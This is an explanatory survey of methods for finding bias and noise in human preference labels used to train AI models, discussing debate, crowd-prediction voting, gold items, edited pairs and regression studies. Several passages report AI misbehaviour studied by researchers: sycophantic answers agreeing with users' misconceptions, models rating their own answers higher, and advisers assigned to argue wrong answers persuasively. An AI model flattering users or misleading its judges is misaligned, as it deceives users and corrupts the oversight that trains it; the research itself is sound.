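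The reviewers' comments suggest that the first group lacked information that the finished projects provided. That group had often assumed that a proposal's method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when it didn't. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first had almost entirely overlooked. One AI idea had earned praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea replaced the study with automatic scoring. Si and colleagues found such changes in six AI ideas, but leaving those ideas out didn't alter the result. The two kinds of project also received nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

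This is good evidence that reviewers of the proposals favoured the AI ideas because they lacked information. But Si and colleagues recruited the two sets of reviewers separately, though from similar populations, so the test wasn't randomised. A better design would have recruited all the reviewers from one pool and randomly assigned half of them to review the proposals and the other half to review the finished projects.

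### Hearing both sides

When raters can't read a source themselves, a developer can have two AI models argue over what it contains. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used, but hid the stories from the raters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A program marked any quotation that matched the text exactly, and raters were told to trust only those.

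Raters who read the debates chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for raters who saw only the question and the two answers. Earlier raters who could read the stories had scored 89% on a similar set, so the debates largely made up for not having the text. Accuracy was 78% when raters had a single AI adviser that the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The final phase used 21 raters and 953 judgements. The researchers had chosen these raters from 30 candidates, partly for agreeing with one another. Selecting for agreement can favour people who share a bias, but these raters were accurate when checked against the answer key.

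Debate has been less reliable elsewhere. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In early tests on the same reading dataset, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Debates in which neither side had a hidden source didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another study found debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

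Carro and colleagues' own experiment with 507 people is more encouraging. It used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy did not improve; it was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

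The two groups started from different levels, so comparing their final accuracy is safer. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With groups that small, a nine-point difference could easily arise by chance. The rise within the debate group is statistically significant, but its final accuracy of 57.6% is still far from reliable, since guessing would score 50%.

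In another condition, small groups discussed the question after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Discussion can only spread knowledge that someone in the group already has, and it can also spread mistakes.

Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight, in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best of the four at a fixed gap in ability.

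### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes a few raters already know the answer, but the majority outvotes them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a way to find this informed minority without an answer key:

1. Each rater chooses an answer.
2. Each rater also predicts what percentage of the other raters will choose it.
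3. The researcher averages the predictions for each answer.
4. The researcher selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that received more votes than the raters predicted.

The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority, because they can see why others would be fooled. Both groups predict many "yes" votes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

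The same reasoning applies to a misleading pair. Suppose 85 of 100 raters choose the confident but wrong answer about medicine and alcohol, and expect 95% of people to choose it. The other 15 may have chosen the correct answer because they know the facts, or by a slip. The votes are the same in both cases, but the predictions differ:

| Why 15 raters chose correctly | Their prediction for the wrong answer | Average prediction for the wrong answer | Actual vote for it | Method selects |
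|---|---|---|---|---|
| They know the facts and expect others to be fooled | 80% | 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 = 92.75% | 85% | The correct answer |
| They slipped and expect others to agree with them | 5% | 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 5 = 81.5% | 85% | The wrong answer |

The method therefore works only if at least some of the dissenting raters know something the majority doesn't. If the 15% dissent on misleading pairs is only random error, the method returns the majority's wrong answer.

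Prelec and colleagues prove that the method works for ideal raters with a model of biased coins. Suppose 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital, but 90% would say yes if it were. Raters know both figures but don't know which case is real. A rater who gives probability c to the second case predicts a yes vote of

90c + 60(1 − c) percent

The average prediction for "yes" is above 60% unless c is zero. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual "yes" vote is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. The proof relies on an answer getting more votes when it is true than when it is false. This holds because people vote according to their evidence, and evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is true.

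Weighting votes by confidence can't replace asking raters to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers. On each question, two thirds of people answer yes. Only the average prediction of the yes vote differs, at 81% for one question and 42% for the other.

The proof assumes a very large group whose members have evidence that is independent given the truth. It also assumes that they know how votes would divide under each possible answer, and that they reason correctly about both the evidence and the votes. The method can still work when people don't meet these conditions exactly. For example, someone who finds the prediction too hard and says 50% only moves the result closer to an ordinary majority vote.

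In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Only the general knowledge test used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, who probably resemble the people who write preference labels. On 81% of that test's questions, the average prediction fell between 40% and 60%, which gave the method little chance to overturn a majority.

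The method also fails when all the evidence supports the wrong answer. A rater who wants an answer to win can deliberately predict few votes for it, though paying for accurate predictions discourages this. For preference labels, the main obstacle is the number of raters. With the informed dissenters in the table, the method would select the correct answer about 82% of the time with 20 raters, but only 56% with five. The method is therefore better suited to flagging suspicious pairs in a small, heavily labeled sample than to settling every label.

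### When help misleads

Extra information can replace one shared bias with another. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce "new consistent biases" that make training worse. Suppose an AI assistant corrects the bias on every misleading pair in the biased pool but wrongly criticizes the better answer on another 10% of pairs, where only 15% of raters still choose that answer. Accuracy rises from 71% to 78%, rather than the 85% it would reach without the new errors, and agreement stays at 74.5%. The new errors may also be harder to find, because the raters now have written reasons for them.

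A directional shift thus shows that the help changed raters' judgements, but not that it improved them. A developer can learn more by randomising which answer is criticised, so that half the raters see a critique of answer A and half see a critique of answer B. If most raters in each group reject the answer they saw criticised, they are following the critique. If both groups favour the same answer, their votes depend on something other than the critique.

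Khan and colleagues did something similar by assigning their single adviser to each answer in turn. They found that more persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. An opponent can expose a false claim that would go unchallenged with a lone adviser. This protection depends on evidence the rater can check, such as the marked quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. For the same reason, if raters have time to read the drug reference, it is a better aid than an AI summary of it.

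A bias that comes from taste may persist however much information raters have. Raters who know that two answers are equally correct can still prefer the one with more headings. If informed and uninformed raters choose the longer answer equally often, the experiment doesn't rule out a shared taste for length or a bias that a different kind of information would have exposed.

### Choosing pairs for expensive checks

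Thorough checks cost too much to use on every pair, so a developer must choose a sample. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 completion bonus, which comes to about $2,700 per project before computing costs and reviews. Looking up a medical fact costs far less, but still much more than a quick preference label.

It is tempting to check only the pairs on which raters disagree, since a unanimous vote looks settled. But if the goal is to find shared bias, the unanimous pairs are the better place to look. With three raters per pair, the vote is unanimous on 61.75% of pairs in both imaginary pools. Checking the majority's choice against the facts would give these error rates:

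| | Unbiased pool | Biased pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 0.5% | 20.3% |
| Pairs that split two to one | 15% | 29% |

Three raters rarely make the same random error on a pair, so frequent errors on unanimous pairs point to a common cause. Among 50 unanimous pairs, a developer could expect about ten errors in the biased pool and probably none in the unbiased pool. Split pairs contain many errors in both pools, so they distinguish the pools less clearly. They are still worth checking if the aim is to correct individual labels.

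Many datasets have only one label per pair, as most of InstructGPT's did. The developer would have to buy extra labels for a random sample before sorting that sample into unanimous and split pairs, or else check a random sample of all the pairs without sorting them.

A developer might draw part of the sample from pairs with other warning signs, such as disagreement between two rater pools or a problem reported by a critic. McAleese and colleagues found that choosing the tasks with the highest-scoring critiques made reviewers more likely to catch a real problem and less likely to encounter an invented one. But a critic can miss the same problems as the raters, so the developer also needs a random sample of the pairs the critic didn't flag.

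Suppose a critic flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels. The developer checks 200 of the flagged labels, chosen at random, and finds 60 errors. Each checked label represents five, so the flagged group contains about 300 errors. The developer also checks 200 of the other 9,000 labels and finds ten errors. Each of these checked labels represents 45, so the unflagged group contains about 450 errors. The estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 750 in 10,000, or 7.5%. A developer who checked only flagged labels would have missed more than half of the errors.

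If checkers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen unanimous pairs, the error rate among all unanimous pairs is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 3% for 100 pairs and 10% for 30. These limits hold only if the checkers would recognise an error, so they should have evidence that the original raters lacked and should not see the original labels.

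## Testing raters with known answers and controlled changes

A developer can also change the pairs that raters judge while keeping the raters and their information the same. If the developer knows how the change should affect a sound judgement, any other effect is an error, and the direction of the error helps show whether it is noise or bias.

| Test | What the developer does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
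|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Mixes in pairs whose better answer the developer knows | How often raters are right on pairs of that kind | Biases on subjects that the gold items leave out |
| Planted errors | Damages a sound answer in one known place | Which mistakes raters overlook | Natural mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Single-feature edits | Changes only an answer's tone, length or layout | The direction and size of a taste for that feature | Features that nobody thought to change |
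| Repeats and rewordings | Asks the same question again, or in other words | Wavering, and sensitivity to wording | Mistakes that raters make every time |

### Gold items and attention checks

The simplest gold items are attention checks, which are so easy that anyone who reads them will pass. They catch people who click at random. Raters in both imaginary pools would pass them, because the biased pool's mistakes don't come from carelessness.

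Gold items can expose a shared bias only if they include misleading pairs. A random sample will include some, but a developer who keeps only the pairs that everyone on the staff finds obvious may throw them out. It also helps to record which answer in each gold pair sounds more confident. Suppose, as before, that the confident answer is wrong on every misleading pair and right on half of the ordinary ones. Raters would then choose correctly at these rates:

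| | Unbiased pool | Biased pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs where the confident answer is right | 85% | 85% |
| Gold pairs where the confident answer is wrong | 85% | 62% |

With 100 randomly chosen gold pairs, chance would rarely produce a gap of 23 points. The overall accuracy of 71% shows that there is a problem, and the gap suggests what the problem is.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that act as judges favour their own answers. This required trustworthy human scores for comparison, so the study combined attention checks, gold items and an agreement score. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained in-house raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness.

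For the attention checks, the team altered answers in simple ways that should earn a low score on a particular quality. They removed raters who failed repeatedly and had others redo the work. For the gold set, a separate team with more expertise and training scored 210 randomly chosen answers. The ordinary raters' accuracy against these scores averaged 91% and was above 84% for every quality. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, although Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28.

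Such a low alpha probably means that most answers received the same score. If only two scores were possible, the two agreement figures would together imply that about 90% of the scores were identical. A rater who gave every answer that score would match about 90% of the gold labels without reading anything. This calculation is rough because the real scales had three to seven points, but it suggests that the 91% is weaker evidence of careful rating than it looks. The attention checks catch raters who always give high scores. Reporting accuracy separately for the gold answers with low scores would also reveal them.

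The combination works well for finding raters who are careless or have misunderstood the guidelines. It would be less likely to reveal a bias that both teams shared, because the gold labels are also human judgements made under the same guidelines.

### Planted errors

A developer who can't find enough pairs with known answers can make them. For example, they might take a correct answer about a medicine, change the maximum dose, and ask raters to compare the two versions or mark any errors.

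Raters who mark errors should also see undamaged answers. A rater who flags 80% of the damaged answers and 10% of the undamaged ones can tell them apart. One who flags 80% and 70% tends to flag answers whether or not they are damaged.

To test whether tone biases raters, a developer can plant the same error in a confident answer and a hesitant one. If raters catch it 70% of the time in the hesitant answer and 40% in the confident one, but flag answers without the planted error equally often in both styles, the confident tone is making them miss errors. This result applies to errors like the planted ones. A wrong number in an otherwise sound answer may be easier to catch than a language model's own mistake, which can come with a supporting argument, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

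### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) reports an early experiment on what raters overlook in language models' answers. The models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, but the design is still useful.

They first asked what an overall quality score captures. Four language models summarised news articles, described products and answered "how to" questions, and the researchers added human-written reference texts, for 900 outputs in all. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked for ten kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall score:

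| Error marked by the second group | Fall in the first group's score |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignoring instructions on format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misrepresenting information in the request | 0.21 |

Repetition therefore lowered an answer's score more than a factual error did. The other four kinds of error, such as harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs.

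The low weight on factual errors may come partly from the method. Regression understates the effect of anything that raters measure noisily, and the second group agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a chance-corrected coefficient, compared with 0.94 for refusals). But if people often miss factual errors, an overall score can't reflect them properly either.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were nearly always paying attention. However, they also marked misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they respond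 to specific questions about it. A developer who splits "quality" into separate questions may therefore still be measuring the same overall impression each time.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use complex, technical language and to use words suited to a child. The models produced 1,500 outputs, some of them without a style instruction. A separate group rated how assertive and complex the outputs were, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

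Because style instructions might change the real number of errors, the three researchers checked 300 outputs themselves and treated their own labels as expert ones. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing each kind of error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Factual errors: crowd, experts | Misrepresented request: crowd, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1%, 12.5% | 8.5%, 14.6% |
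| No instruction | 4.3%, 20.3% | 5.0%, 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2%, 24.6% | 2.6%, 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1%, 25.0% | 4.1%, 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4%, 18.6% | 2.4%, 10.2% |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every style, and tone reversed their ranking of the answers. The experts found about twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found less than a third as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. Random carelessness would lower the crowdworkers' counts in every style, but it wouldn't make the worse answers look better. The bias appeared even though the instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

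The expert figures are based on at most about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between crowd and experts widens with assertiveness, from 5 points to 22. The experts had also designed the study and knew its hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Assertive outputs scored slightly higher overall than outputs with no instruction (3.84 against 3.75), and cautious outputs scored much lower (2.95). The cautious instruction changed more than the tone, so these scores don't cleanly measure a preference for confidence. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the models refused 24% of requests under that instruction, compared with 3.5% without it.

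### Measuring a bias with edited pairs

A cleaner test changes one feature and nothing else. The developer writes a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer, with the same claims in both, and asks raters which is better. Raters with no taste for either tone should split evenly. If the confident version wins with frequency w, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a score advantage b:

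b = ln( w / (1 − w) )

Suppose the confident version wins 248 of 400 comparisons, or 62%. Then b = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 57% to 67%, so b probably lies between 0.29 and 0.70. About 135 comparisons would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Detecting a win rate of 53% would take about 2,200 comparisons.

The win rate also indicates that a tone bias of this size can reverse only close verdicts. If confidence is worth 0.49, a confident wrong answer will beat a hesitant correct one only when the correct answer's advantage in content is below 0.49, which means the correct answer would win less than 62% of the time if both had the same tone.

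The misleading pairs in the biased pool, where 85% of raters choose the wrong answer, would require a larger effect of confidence, b. If raters couldn't judge the content at all, b would have to be 1.73, which means the more confident of two versions with the same claims would win 85% of comparisons. If raters would otherwise choose the correct answer 85% of the time, b would have to be 3.47, and the more confident version would win 97% of comparisons. Strong biases of this kind are therefore more likely on subjects where raters know little, so the developer should estimate b separately for each subject.

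Asking raters to choose between two versions of an answer that differ only in tone can exaggerate their bias toward confidence, because they have nothing else to choose by. A rater who uses tone only to break ties might pick the confident version every time, even if they would never pick a less accurate answer for its tone.

Swapping the tones of two different answers avoids this problem. Half the raters see answer X in a confident tone and answer Y in a hesitant one, and the other half see the reverse. Suppose X wins 87% of the time in the confident tone and 62% in the hesitant one. The log-odds are 1.90 and 0.49. Their average, 1.20, is X's advantage in content, and half their difference, 0.71, is the effect of tone.

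The swap can measure a bias that every rater shares, using one rater pool and without the developer knowing whether X or Y is correct. But the developer needs a good reason to think that the feature is irrelevant to the target. Headings could be relevant if they help a reader find the right step in a long answer, and a confident tone is useful information if the writer is confident only when right.

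It is also difficult to change only one feature. A longer version usually contains more information, and Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness and complexity changed together even when the researchers tried to change only one. A second person can check that both versions make the same claims, and a separate group can rate both versions on the features that were supposed to stay the same.

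### Repeated and reworded questions

Showing raters the same pair twice measures how much they waver but, as with the reliability-stability matrix, can't expose a lasting bias.

Rewording a question can reveal a shared bias as well as noise. If raters are randomly split into two halves that see different wordings with the same meaning, random variation in individual answers should largely cancel out within each half. A difference between the two averages that is too large to be chance must then come from the wording.

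Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and the one from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% of these were "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced one day and evasive another. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts. Because they selected cases with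 large differences, the 44 cases don't show how common such differences are.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it compared seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, three of which it considered equivalent. Raters scored the two prompts in an equivalent pair within 15 points 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms.

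Some of this variation may be reasonable. In one supposedly equivalent pair, one version asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and omits that condition. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In a small additional survey with minimal wording changes, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores.

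### Why removing inconsistent raters doesn't settle the label

The finding that consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and that removing the others flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, comes from a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

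inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance for random sets of that rater's scores)

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues ranked the raters by their ratios and split them at the median.

A high ratio on this measure can reflect careful judgement rather than inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who scores each prompt on its details tends to have a higher ratio than one who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm.

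The size of the effect is also uncertain. In their detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure combines the two comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 changes, or 11% of the prompts. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, with 64% in the middle of their intended harm scale, and labels on borderline prompts flip easily. A more typical dataset would probably have fewer label changes.

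Even a large number of flips wouldn't show which label is right. Suppose 100 people judge whether a harmless question about medicine is harmful:

| Raters | Vote "harmful" | Vote "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 consistent | 30, because they object to any mention of drugs | 20 |
| 50 inconsistent | 15 | 35 |
| All 100 | 45 | 55 |

The full group correctly votes "harmless". Removing the inconsistent raters leaves a 30-to-20 majority for "harmful". With different numbers, removing them could just as easily correct a mistake, and the developer would need other evidence to tell which had happened.

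PluriHarms can't supply that evidence because Li and colleagues asked people to rate harm according to their own values. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Such rater characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between them. These differences show that a label can depend on who gives it, but they don't identify a correct score.

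Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test based on repeated questions. They recommend looking for such misreadings by interviewing raters about how they reach their judgements, or by using statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups. The statistical tests would miss a misreading common to every group, so interviews are more useful for detecting shared bias.

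Repeats are at least cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats, a rater who is consistent 75% of the time could easily score from 55% to 95%. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random over a long job, but not to rank careful raters.

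### Searching existing labels for biases

Edits and gold items can test only for biases that a developer already suspects. To find others, researchers look for features that predict which answer raters choose.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature received a value of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if there was no difference. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

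P(A beats B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φ₁ is the value of the first feature, and α₁ measures how strongly it predicts the raters' choice when the other features are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 readable features therefore capture much of what a reward model can learn from these labels.

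No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. At that maximum, an answer with the feature wins 56% of contests against otherwise equal answers, which is an advantage of 0.24 on the reward model's scale. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

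This method still requires someone to write the list of features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) finds the features automatically. It starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from a few elements of a large dictionary. Many of these elements correspond to something a person can recognise, and the researchers look for the ones that predict raters' choices. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead compresses the labels into written principles, which a developer can inspect for bias.

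Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If the two answers in each pair always have the same tone, the labels can't reveal a preference for confident answers, however strong that preference is.

A correlation found by a search isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs because it more often includes the necessary details. Raters from the unbiased pool, who choose the better answer 85% of the time and don't care about length, will choose the longer answer in 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 60.5% of pairs. A bias can also be hidden. If padding makes the longer answer better in only 40% of pairs, the same raters will choose it 43% of the time, so a pool that chooses it half the time favours length even though it looks neutral.

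Agreement with the user has the same problem, since users are often right and a correct answer will then agree with them. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by including truthfulness in their regression. But GPT-4 had judged the truthfulness, and where it was wrong, the estimated effect of agreement could include some of the effect of correctness. Causation can also run the other way. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an output's assertiveness and its quality score, and note that raters may perceive good answers as more assertive.

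*Play Favorites* deals with a similar problem in language models that judge their own answers. A model may score its own work higher because it is biased or because its work is better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore compare answers that human raters scored equally. In one illustration, the model gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own equally good one, so the bias is 0.25. A developer could test raters for length bias in the same way, using gold scores to measure quality, as long as the people who set those scores don't share the bias.

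After finding that raters' preferences correlated with agreement with the user, Sharma and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, compared each pair of answers, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human preferences, also usually scored the corrections higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

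This is better evidence of a problem than the regression, because agreeing with a misconception can't be the correct answer. But it doesn't isolate agreement as the cause. The researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing answer, and they don't describe a similar selection for the corrections. Some raters may therefore have preferred the agreeing answers because they were better written. Comparing them with equally polished corrections could test this.
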